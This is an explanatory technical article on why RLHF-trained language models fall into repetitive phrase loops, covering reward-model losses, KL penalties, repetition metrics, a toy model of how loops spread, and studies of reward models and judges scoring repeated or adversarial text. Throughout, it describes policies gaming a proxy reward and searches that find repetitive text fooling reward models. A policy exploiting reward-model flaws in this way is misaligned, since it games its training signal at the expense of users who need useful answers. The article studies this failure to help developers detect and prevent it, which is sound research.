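# Repetitive Phrase Loops Rewarded by Learned Reward Models in RLHF

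## How a reward model trains a language model, and how repetition is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of text. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a number, and the language model is then trained to write answers that get a high number. One known failure of the method is that the language model repeats itself. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small German-to-English translation model using a score learned from expert ratings of translations. One translation in the paper starts with a muddled list of foster children in fiction (Pip, Superman, Jane Eyre), then repeats "and then, you know" with small variations until the text stops. About 40% of its runs of three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words)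 are repeats, but the learned score did not penalize such translations.

A loop is a word, phrase, sentence or list item repeated again and again within one answer. Knowing what the score consists of and how an update uses it helps explain how training can produce a loop.

### The training cycle

Asking people to rate every answer after every update would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore collect the human judgments first and train a reward model to imitate them. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a tutorial for the company's training library, does this with pairs of answers from the question site Stack Exchange, where users' votes show which answer people preferred. For each pair, training minimises the loss

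$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_j) - r_\phi(x, y_k)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_j$ the answer people preferred, $y_k$ the other answer, and $r_\phi(x, y)$ the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score difference into a number between 0 and 1 that we can read as the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_j$. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points behind.

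The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. It also has no term for repetition. A reward model learns to give loops lower scores if the training pairs contain loops and people preferred the other answer. If the pairs contain hardly any loops, the loss barely constrains the score of a looping answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the score a proxy objective because it correlates with what users want but is not the same thing. One of his examples of a policy exploiting this mismatch is repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

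The policy is the language model in training. In each round, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation step changes the policy's parameters. This step uses each answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline such as the batch average. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so the best answer has an advantage of +1 and the worst has −1. The update makes the best answer's tokens more probable and the worst answer's tokens less probable. The update does not depend on why an answer scored well, so if the best answer contains the same sentence twice, the second copy also becomes more probable. The next round samples from the changed policy, so the repetition can grow.

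Most RLHF runs add a restraint. The policy maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled answers. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The average difference of the two logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a common range for $\beta$ in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course. At $\beta = 0.05$,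 a sampled token whose probability has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the reward by 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035 points.

Without the KL penalty, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, the policy can drift into gibberish that still gets a high score. The penalty increases with distance from the reference model, but repetition only sometimes moves the policy far from it. Models trained by ordinary next-token prediction often already give repetitive text a high probability, as Pang and colleagues point out, so loops of that sort incur little penalty.

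Two algorithms for the update are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward at each point of an answer, and computes an advantage for each token. It also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction (such as 20%) in the direction its advantage favours. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer. PPO can therefore in principle treat a good opening and the loop that follows it differently, whereas GRPO with one score per answer raises or lowers the probability of both together. PPO usually subtracts the KL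 penalty from the reward, and GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

The same cycle runs with other sources of reward. A process reward model scores each step of an answer. A language-model judge is a general language model that developers prompt to grade answers in place of a trained reward model. A rule-based reward comes from a program, such as one that checks the final answer to a maths problem. Evidence about looping has to be separated by reward source. A policy may loop under a rule-based reward because the program checks only the final answer, and such looping is not evidence about what human raters preferred.

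### Three forms of repetition

In the most obvious kind of loop, the model never produces the end token that would finish its answer, so the software cuts the answer off at a fixed length. The share of answers cut off this way is easy to compute and can warn of loops, but it also includes long answers that ran out of room. *Demystifying OPD* (2026), which studies student models that learn from a teacher using answers the students sampled themselves, calls this share the truncation rate. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calls it the clip ratio.

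*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) uses a much stricter test, counting a response as looping only if the same run of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. When each model always took its most probable next token, 76% of responses from the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped, against 4% for QwQ-32B. Raising the threshold from 20 occurrences to 60 affects some models more than others. The figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B falls only to 72%, but the figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B falls from 37% to 22%, moving it from above OpenThinker3-1.5B to below it.

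Other answers repeat a sentence or a list item and then finish normally, so checking for truncation does not detect them. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measures the share of sentences that are identical to the one directly before. This detects back-to-back repeats, but an answer that alternates between two sentences would score zero.

A stock phrase recurs across answers to different prompts. In one run by Pang and colleagues, the translation model began using the word "conduct" whatever the source text was about. It wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus and that a newspaper conducts military information. In another run, the recurring phrase was "in accordance with". Counts made within single answers miss such a phrase when each answer contains it only once. Detecting it requires counting across many answers, as the same team did for the ellipsis when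 they tracked the share of sampled translations that contained one.

### Counting repetition within an answer

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The repetition rate is the share of an answer's n-grams that have already occurred in it, or

$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word counts as a token, the sentence "the plan is good and the plan is good and the plan is good" has 14 tokens and 12 three-word runs. Only 5 of these runs are distinct ("the plan is", "plan is good", "is good and", "good and the", "and the plan"), so the other 7 are repeats and the repetition rate is 7/12, or about 0.58.

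The rate depends on n. For the same sentence, it is 8/13, or 0.62, with two-word runs and 0 with ten-word runs, because the five runs of that length all differ. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), on reward models for mathematical reasoning, removes code blocks and formulas from the text, then uses the larger of the two-token and three-token values as its repeat score.

*HAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, counts tokens instead of runs. It divides the number of tokens inside repeated n-grams by the length of the answer. Each of the example's 14 words is in a three-word run that occurs more than once, so the score is 1.0. A variant that exempts the first occurrence of each run would count only the last nine words and give 0.64.

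The longest repeated substring ratio is the length of the longest stretch of text that occurs at least twice, divided by the length of the whole text. In the example that stretch is "the plan is good and the plan is good", nine words that begin at word 1 and again at word 6. The ratio is 9/14, or 0.64, if the two copies may overlap, and 5/14, or 0.36, if they may not. This measure detects one long copied passage better than many short ones. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) used it to track a maths model during reinforcement learning. The ratio was high at the start, mainly because the model kept repeating the command that puts a box around a final answer, and it dropped within 15 training steps.

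Cheng and colleagues use a suffix-based score that accounts for all the repeated stretches of an answer. A suffix is the text from some position to the end. If two suffixes begin with the same words, those words occur twice in the answer, and the length of the shared beginning is the length of the repeat. In the example, the suffixes from words 1 and 6 share nine words, and those from words 6 and 11 share four. Comparing every pair directly would be slow for an answer of thousands of tokens. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) describes a faster method, which sorts the suffixes alphabetically so that those with the same beginning are adjacent, then measures only the overlap between neighbours. Cheng and colleagues treat an answer with a score above 0.2 as highly repetitive. They note that their score misses repetition in near-synonyms, where the words change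 but the meaning doesn't. Counts of exact n-grams also miss this kind of repetition.

The names of these measures are not standard. *Demystifying OPD* uses "repetition rate" to mean the share of answers that a compression program flags as highly repetitive. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), on how language models use pronouns, uses it to mean the share of distinct n-grams in a text that occur more than once, averaged geometrically over lengths one to four. For the 14-word sentence, this gives 1.0, while the definition above gives 0.58. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula and the same n.

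Ordinary prose repeats itself too, so a value needs something to stand against. Pang and colleagues report that human reference translations of long passages have a mean rate of 0.12 for three-token runs, and that 93% of translations of such passages stay below 0.2. The looping translation, at 0.397, is well outside that range. (Their 0.2 and the 0.2 of the suffix-based score belong to different scales.)

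Length is a more awkward problem, because a phrase has more chances to recur in a longer text and RLHF often changes how long answers are. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three definitions of looping and found that all three mostly tracked length. One, computed over a fixed window, had correlations with word count of 0.86 to 0.95. An apparent 29-fold drop in looping after fine-tuning turned out to be due to length alone. Dividing by length did not fix the problem. The paper recommends a comparison that holds length constant by design, but studies that report a rise in repetition during training do not always make one.

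### Penalties in training and in decoding

The term "repetition penalty" refers to two different interventions. Here, unless otherwise stated, it means an amount that developers subtract during training from the reward of an answer that contains repeated text, as in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). The penalty lowers the advantage of such answers, which changes the update to the policy's parameters.

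A decoding penalty is a sampling setting that, before each token is drawn, lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. It does not change the model's parameters, so the tendency to loop returns when the penalty is turned off. A low repetition rate measured with the penalty on is therefore weak evidence about what the policy learned in training.

The setting does not always work. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model that writes text byte by byte, with a vocabulary of only 256 entries. Every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalty lowered the scores of nearly all of them together and the loops continued. Blocking repeated runs of bytes was not a solution either, because it would have interfered with 41% of the steps in normal text.

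A decoding penalty that suppresses loops can also suppress useful text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that a repetition penalty removed the loops of both a base model and its fine-tuned version. The base model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise, and the fine-tuned model lost 9.7. The paper's interpretation is that the fine-tuned model's repeated passages were part of its reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the penalty interfered with ordinary words and symbols that an argument has to repeat.

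## Why small reward differences can make repetition spread

Language models loop even before any reward training. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-2 Large, which was trained only to predict the next token. They had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page, and counted a passage as looping if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, 73.66% of passages looped. When the model drew each token at random according to its probabilities, only 0.22% did, about the same as the 0.28% in human text.

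Settings between these two extremes produced intermediate looping rates. Sampling temperature rescales the token probabilities, and values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.7, with the choice restricted to the 40 most probable tokens, 8.86% of passages looped.

In RLHF, the policy usually samples its training answers from its full probability distribution or close to it, so most runs start with few loops. Loops can become common because each repeat within an answer makes the next one more probable, and because a reward advantage for looping answers makes the policy produce more of them over successive updates.

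### Why one repeat leads to another

*Learning to Break the Loop* measured the effect within a text. It fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and compared each token's probability in the later copies with its probability in the first. For example, it compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable. Further copies raised the probabilities almost steadily until they levelled off. This happened even with sentences of random tokens, but probabilities rose faster for sentences that were already likely under the model, as a model's own sentences tend to be. Holtzman and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length.

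Training can reverse this tendency. The same paper fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that was lowest when each copy was half as probable as the one before. Afterwards, the probabilities fell with each repeat instead of rising. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token runs dropped from 44.2% to 22.0%. That is still far above the 1.1% in human text, so sentence-level self-reinforcement explains only part of the problem.

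Training data also contributes to repetition. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues sorted five text collections by how repetitive they were, cut each into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and greedy decoding amplified the repetition in the data more than tenfold. Repetitive documents may differ from others in other ways too, so the team also trained models on complete collections while randomly hiding repeated phrases in the preceding text. On Wikipedia text, this cut repeated two-token runs from 47.05% to 9.78%, while hiding random words reduced them only to 38.33%. Hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text.

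The policy in an RLHF run has usually been instruction-tuned already, and this tuning affects how often it loops when RLHF begins. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, the model's rate of repeated two-token runs fell from 47.79% to 15.08%. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a more repetitive instruction set raised the rate to 54.10%.

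Looping has returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* attributes much of it to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof the training text moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell the right next step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice, so under greedy decoding the model goes back every time. In the paper's experiment, a small model trained on a graph puzzle with this structure looped between two nodes and solved only 5.48% of puzzles under greedy decoding, when guessing would have solved 20%. Real models fit the pattern to some extent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard competition problems and 13% at easy ones.

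The paper also tested where the growing confidence within a loop might come from. In one version of the puzzle, one training example in every thousand was an endless loop. The trained model then became more and more likely to continue a loop the longer it had lasted, with the probability approaching 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. So a tiny amount of looping text in the training data can be enough to produce self-reinforcement, at least in a small model. (The authors later corrected a padding error in these experiments. The correction changed the strength of the effect in a second version of the puzzle, but they report that the main conclusions held.)

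Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, measured what changes inside a model as a loop begins. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. When a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model began to loop, the probability of its top token jumped and its uncertainty about the next token fell towards zero. Its sentences repeated ideas before they repeated wording, so an n-gram count detects such a loop late. The paper links the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model predicts the next one. Most of the weight went to the very first tokens and the most recent ones, so once the recent text is repetitive, the model predicts mainly from repeated text.

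The effect of model size on looping seems to depend on the kind of loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait...* found that larger models within a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size. In their figures for the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.43% of answers at 8 billion parameters to 4.29% at 32 billion, but loops of repeated digits rose from 18.86% to 26.43%, so the two trends nearly cancel in the total. The statement figures are the relevant ones for phrase loops, and they agree with the finding in *Wait, Wait, Wait...*.

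Decoding penalties do not reliably stop these loops. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that up to 4% or more of outputs from open reasoning models still degenerated under the standard penalties. In one example, QwQ-32B repeated a token until the penalty on it grew too large, then began repeating another.

### How looping grows from update to update

A toy model shows how a reward difference affects this tendency. Each answer either loops or does not, and the share of looping answers, $p$, is the same for every prompt. Looping answers score $D$ more than the others on average. The expected reward is then a constant plus $pD$.

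It is convenient to work with the log-odds of looping, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because they can take any value while $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,(pD) = p(1-p)D$$

An update with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,p(1-p)D$ to the log-odds of looping. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears because the policy learns about loops only by sampling them and comparing them with other answers. The factor is about 0.01 when 1% of answers loop and 0.25 when half do, so the same reward gap $D$ changes the log-odds about 25 times as much in the second case.

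Treating the updates as a continuous process gives the number needed to go from a share $p_0$ to a share $p_1$:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{1}{\eta D}\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}\,\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

With $\eta D = 1$, the looping rate takes about 51 updates to rise from 1% to 2%, but only about 57 more to reach 50%. While loops are rare, each doubling takes roughly half as long as the one before, so the growth is faster than exponential. A developer watching a chart of the looping rate would see it rise by just one percentage point over the first 51 updates and could easily dismiss the change as noise.

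Looping takes about 905 updates to grow from 0.1% to 1% of answers at the same settings. Two runs with the same reward model can therefore end very differently if one starts from a policy that loops in 1% of its answers and the other from a policy that loops in 0.1%. Halving the reward gap $D$ doubles all of these update counts.

### What normalising the advantages does

Many training setups divide advantages by the standard deviation of the reward. In the toy model, where looping is the only thing that makes scores differ, that standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gradient by it gives

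$$\frac{p(1-p)D}{D\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

$D$ cancels out, so at a step size of 1, looping answers now take about 20 updates to go from 1% to 50%, whether they score a full point more than other answers or a thousandth of a point more.

| Change in the share of looping answers | Updates without normalisation ($\eta D = 1$) | Updates with normalisation ($\eta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 |
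| 1% to 2% | 51 | 6 |
| 2% to 50% | 57 | 14 |

These figures assume the standard deviation comes from a large batch. GRPO's groups are small, which slows the growth somewhat. With groups of eight and a looping share of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no loop and contribute nothing. In a group with exactly one loop, the looping answer gets an advantage of 2.65 for any positive reward gap. When averaged over all possible groups, the looping share takes a little over 40 updates to grow from 1% to 50%.

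$D$ drops out only if nothing else affects the score. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy, tone, length and other qualities. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the gap for looping is 0.1, normalisation leaves the gap at about 0.1, and looping takes roughly 1,080 updates to climb from 1% to 50%, instead of 20. After normalisation, the gap's effect therefore depends on its size relative to the spread of all the scores. A tiny gap is most dangerous when the answers would otherwise score nearly the same, for instance on easy prompts that the policy has already mastered.

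### Zero and negative gaps

If $D$ is zero, the reward pushes the policy neither towards loops nor away from them. Looping can still increase, because all of a policy's behaviour depends on the same parameters. An update that makes answers longer, or concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, may raise the looping rate as a side effect. This may have happened to the translation model of Pang and colleagues, whose learned score did not penalise repetition.

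A negative gap reduces looping, but the factor $p(1-p)$ still applies. With $\eta D = -1$, looping takes about 108 updates to fall from 50% to 1%, and another 905 to fall to 0.1%. A reward model that scores loops lower will therefore make frequent looping rare quickly, but a small amount will persist for a long time and can grow again if the gap later turns positive.

The gap $D$ can turn positive because it averages over the looping answers the policy currently writes. A reward model might rate an answer slightly higher when its main point appears twice and much lower when it appears twenty times. In that case, $D$ is positive while nearly all the repetition is mild, so training encourages repetition. A second copy also makes a third more probable, a self-reinforcement effect that *Learning to Break the Loop* measures. Whether training then corrects itself depends on how much the reward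 model lowers its score for longer loops, which $D$ alone cannot show.

The toy model leaves out several other things. Real batches are finite, and at a looping share of 0.1%, about 60% of batches of 512 answers contain no loop, so early growth depends heavily on chance. Looping rates also differ between prompts, and a few prompts may have high rates long before the average rises. PPO's clipping can slow the growth. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which can cancel part of the effect of $D$, as normalisation does. The calculated numbers of updates are therefore not forecasts for any real run. The shape of the curve, slow at first and then fast, is more useful because it follows from the policy having to sample loops before it can learn from them.

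### How far the KL penalty lets looping go

So far, any positive gap eventually makes every answer loop. The KL penalty puts a limit on this. For the full set of possible answers, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The toy model gives the same result in a simpler form. If $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds of looping under the reference model, the gradient with the penalty included is

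$$p(1-p)\,\big[D - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The push stops when the bracket reaches zero, at $z = z_{\text{ref}} + D/\beta$, so training multiplies the odds of looping by $\exp(D/\beta)$. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that RLHF with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. On that reading, $\exp(D/\beta)$ is the strength of the evidence for looping.

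Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects because the gap is divided by $\beta$ inside an exponential. Suppose the reference model loops in 0.1% of its answers and the gap $D$ is 0.5 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of looping grow by a factor of about 148, and looping reaches about 13%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 22,000, and looping reaches about 96%. Half the answers loop at a $\beta$ of about 0.072. All three values of $\beta$ lie inside the range that Lambert gives as common. If $D$ is zero, the optimum is the reference model's own 0.1%, so the penalty does supply the correction missing from a reward model that scores looping and non-looping answers equally. If $D$ is −0.5, looping falls to less than 0.001% at $\beta = 0.1$.

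A short run may stop well before reaching these end points. The penalty is multiplied by the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the reward, so it also corrects rare loops slowly.

Normalising advantages can weaken the KL penalty. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL term. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a raw gap of 0.05 becomes 0.5 in the update. In the toy model, that raises looping from 0.1% to 13% or 96%, depending on which of the two values of $\beta$ is used. Without normalisation, the raw gap would multiply the odds of looping by less than 3 at either value. A developer who chooses $\beta$ by looking at raw scores may therefore overestimate how much the penalty limits looping.

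### Why later repeats cost little

The penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer, and the reference model's probability for each token depends on the preceding text, including any repeats the policy has already written. After several copies of a sentence, the reference model will therefore usually assign a high probability to another copy.

Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.001 to starting a sentence again, and training has raised the policy's probability to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty for that one choice is 0.05 × ln 500, or about 0.31 points of reward. Once the loop is running, suppose the reference model gives each further token of it a probability of 0.99. Even if the policy is certain of the next token, the penalty is only 0.05 × ln(1/0.99), or 0.0005 points, per token, so another 100 tokens of the loop add about 0.05 points. The penalty for 100 tokens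 of new text would be about 3.5 points if the policy gave each token twice the probability the reference model gives it.

The penalty therefore falls mostly on starting the loop and does little to limit its length. In this example, repeating a ten-token sentence adds at most 0.005 points to the penalty. If the reward model adds even 0.01 points for each extra copy, the policy gains by continuing until something else stops it, such as the length limit. A reward that accumulates over an answer makes this more likely, and at least one logged training run with a process reward model collapsed into repetition.

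The figure of 0.99 is an assumption, and the argument weakens if the real value is lower. If the reference model gave each repeated token a probability of 0.5, the KL penalty for a near-certain policy would be up to 3.5 points per 100 tokens, as much as for the new text. Instruction tuning on data with little repetition may lower the probability that the reference model gives to repeated tokens. Fine-tuning like that in *Learning to Break the Loop*, where each copy made the next less probable, should also lower it. With such a reference model, the penalty would grow with every further copy, although this is a prediction from the arithmetic and not a result from an RLHF experiment.

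## How reward models score repeated text

The growth of looping depends on the gap $D$, the average difference in score between looping answers and others. Researchers can measure part of this gap without reinforcement learning by adding a repeat to a fixed answer and comparing the two scores. In published tests with similar designs, some reward models clearly score verbatim copies lower, but reworded copies often lose little or no score, and a deliberate search can find repetitive gibberish that scores far above a good answer.

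### Scores inside a single answer

Most reward models give each answer a single score, which does not show where a repeat gained or lost points. A token-level reward model scores every token, and a segment-level reward model scores short runs of words. Yin, Yang and colleagues trained both kinds and compared their scores on text that came up during policy training (*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, 2025).

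To cut an answer into segments, they use the language model from which training starts. At each position, this model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every possible next token $v$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

measures how uncertain that prediction is. After "tectonic", the word "plates" is almost certain, so the entropy is low. After a full stop, many words could follow and the entropy jumps. A token starts a new segment if the entropy at its position is above 1.75, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. With cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, segments averaged about three to seven words. A cutoff of 1.5 made smaller pieces and led to a weaker policy.

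The human labels record only which of two whole answers people preferred. Training therefore averages the segment scores of each answer and applies the usual pairwise loss to the averages. The reward model must learn which segments deserve the credit without labels for individual segments.

One of the texts explains what causes earthquakes, then repeats a sentence about tectonic plates and accumulated stress. The segment-level model gave the repeats consistently low scores. The token-level model still gave high scores to some tokens inside the repeats, even in the second one. Yin and colleagues attribute this to tokens lacking complete meaning. A left-to-right reward model has to score a fragment of a word without access to the rest. In an ordinary answer about Buddhism, the token-level model also gave high scores to scattered pieces of words such as "Truths" and "meditation". Its high scores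 inside the repeated sentence may therefore be general noise rather than a tendency to reward repetition.

This comparison is qualitative. It uses one repetitive text, and the paper shows the scores as shades of colour, with darker shades for higher rewards. We cannot tell from the shading how often the token-level model makes this mistake, or whether it gives a second copy a lower total score than the first.

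Longer loops might also cause problems for the segment-level model. Duan and colleagues found that the entropy of a model's next-token predictions falls towards zero once it loops. If the entropy stays below the cutoff across many copies, they merge into a single segment, which gets one score and counts only once in the average. The earthquake text has too few copies to test this.

### Features that lower the score

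A sparse autoencoder can show what inside a reward model responds to repetition. It is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a web address. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied the method to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's public set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. The internal state at each token was about 4,000 numbers, and they obtained about 32,000 features per layer.

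To find the features that most affect the score, the researchers took the 2,000 answer pairs with the largest score differences. The direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation, which means removing that feature's contribution and running the rest of the model as usual. Ablating 32,000 features one by one would take too long, so they first estimated all the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching, and then ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimates. In one example, removing a feature that responds to "I don't know" raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

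The search found a feature that is active on repeated text and lowers the reward score. Ablating it closed only part of the gap between a repeated answer and its alternatives. A second feature, active on punctuation after repeated text, accounted for more of the gap. In one example, ablating both features brought most of the scores level.

The result was weaker over a larger set of four wordings and five questions. Ablation raised the scores of exact repeats most, had a small effect on those of paraphrases and did not change those of the baseline answers. It closed only part of the gap, even when Riggs and Brinkmann also ablated the next few most influential features. The remaining gap may come from features they did not find or from other faults in the repeated answers.

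These features respond mainly to wording, so they are less sensitive to a point repeated in different words. To the extent that they determine the score, a policy would lose less reward by rephrasing its last point than by copying it.

The tests used prompts of fewer than 100 tokens, and the repeated text seems to have been the assistant's earlier reply in the same conversation, which is different from a sentence repeated twenty times in one answer. The reward model was also weak. On its training data, it scored preferred answers only 1.36 points above rejected ones on average, about as much as the single "I don't know" feature accounted for in the example above.

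A commenter on the post looked for the origin of another feature, which lowers the score of web addresses. "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 training pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. The penalty for repeated text may have a similar source, and counting repetitive answers in the same pairs would be a simple check.

### Duplicated lists and language-model judges

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether three language-model judges favored repetitive answers. They chose 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then inserted the reworded list before the original, doubling the number of items. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original.

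Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 28%. All three judges correctly declared a tie when given two identical answers, so the failures were not random errors in comparing texts.

The padded answers were also longer, and Zheng and colleagues designed the test to detect a preference for length. The test cannot show whether the judges failed to detect the duplication or detected it and still favoured the longer text. Padding the same answers with new but useless items would help distinguish these explanations.

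Cruder repetition is easier to detect. In another example from the same paper, the base model LLaMA-13B had to name three ways in which bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. All three of its items said that the money supply would increase. GPT-4 called the answer repetitive and preferred the other one, though the answer also lacked real examples.

These judges are now three years old. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent results for language models with additional training as judges, which it tested alongside ordinary reward models.

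### Repeated phrases added to benchmark answers

*reWordBench* starts from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. It changes the text in ways that should not affect which answer is better, and measures how often a reward model still ranks the pair correctly. One change appends five empty phrases to the prompt and to both answers, each drawn at random from "and true is true" and "and false is not true". Another appends a made-up Twitter handle, which is also meaningless but not repetitive.

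| Model | Original accuracy | With repeated phrases | With a Twitter handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% | 82% | 90% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% | 83% | 80% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% | 79% | 84% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 90% | 89% | 90% |
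| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (judge) | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B (judge) | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The repeated phrases reduced the accuracy of six of the seven reward models by 2 to 7 percentage points and barely affected the judges. The seventh, QRM, became more accurate, but it also improved with the Twitter handle and several other changes, so repetition is probably not the cause. For the other six, the phrases reduced accuracy more than the handle did. However, the phrases are also much longer, at 20 to 25 words, and contain statements about truth that might affect the score, so the difference between the two columns cannot be attributed to repetition alone.

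The table also does not show whether repetition raises or lowers scores, because both answers contain the added phrases. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer 2 points and the worse one 1 point, and the phrases add 3 points to each. The model still ranks the answers correctly, so its accuracy does not change, even though it strongly rewards the repetition. Wu and colleagues note that some of their changes shift the raw scores drastically while hardly affecting accuracy, and warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

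Another of their tests puts a copy of the better answer in the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it, and leaves both answers unchanged. Only the better answer then repeats earlier text verbatim. All ten models became less accurate, by 3 to 43 percentage points. URM dropped from 87% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. Either a penalty for text that repeats the conversation, like the one Riggs and Brinkmann found, or a penalty for using text that the prompt says to ignore would produce this pattern.

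### Searching for repetitive text that scores high

Fixed changes like these test only the kinds of repetition a researcher thought of. An adversarial search instead trains a language model to find texts that a reward model scores incorrectly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded the searching model for answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low. The answers also had to score above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

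The search found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B can give high scores to answers that only repeat the prompt. Human annotators agreed that the attacks on this reward model produced the worse answer in every pair they examined, but that result covers all the attacks, not only the repeated prompts. The same method exposed different weaknesses in two other reward models, one of which gave high scores to text without punctuation.

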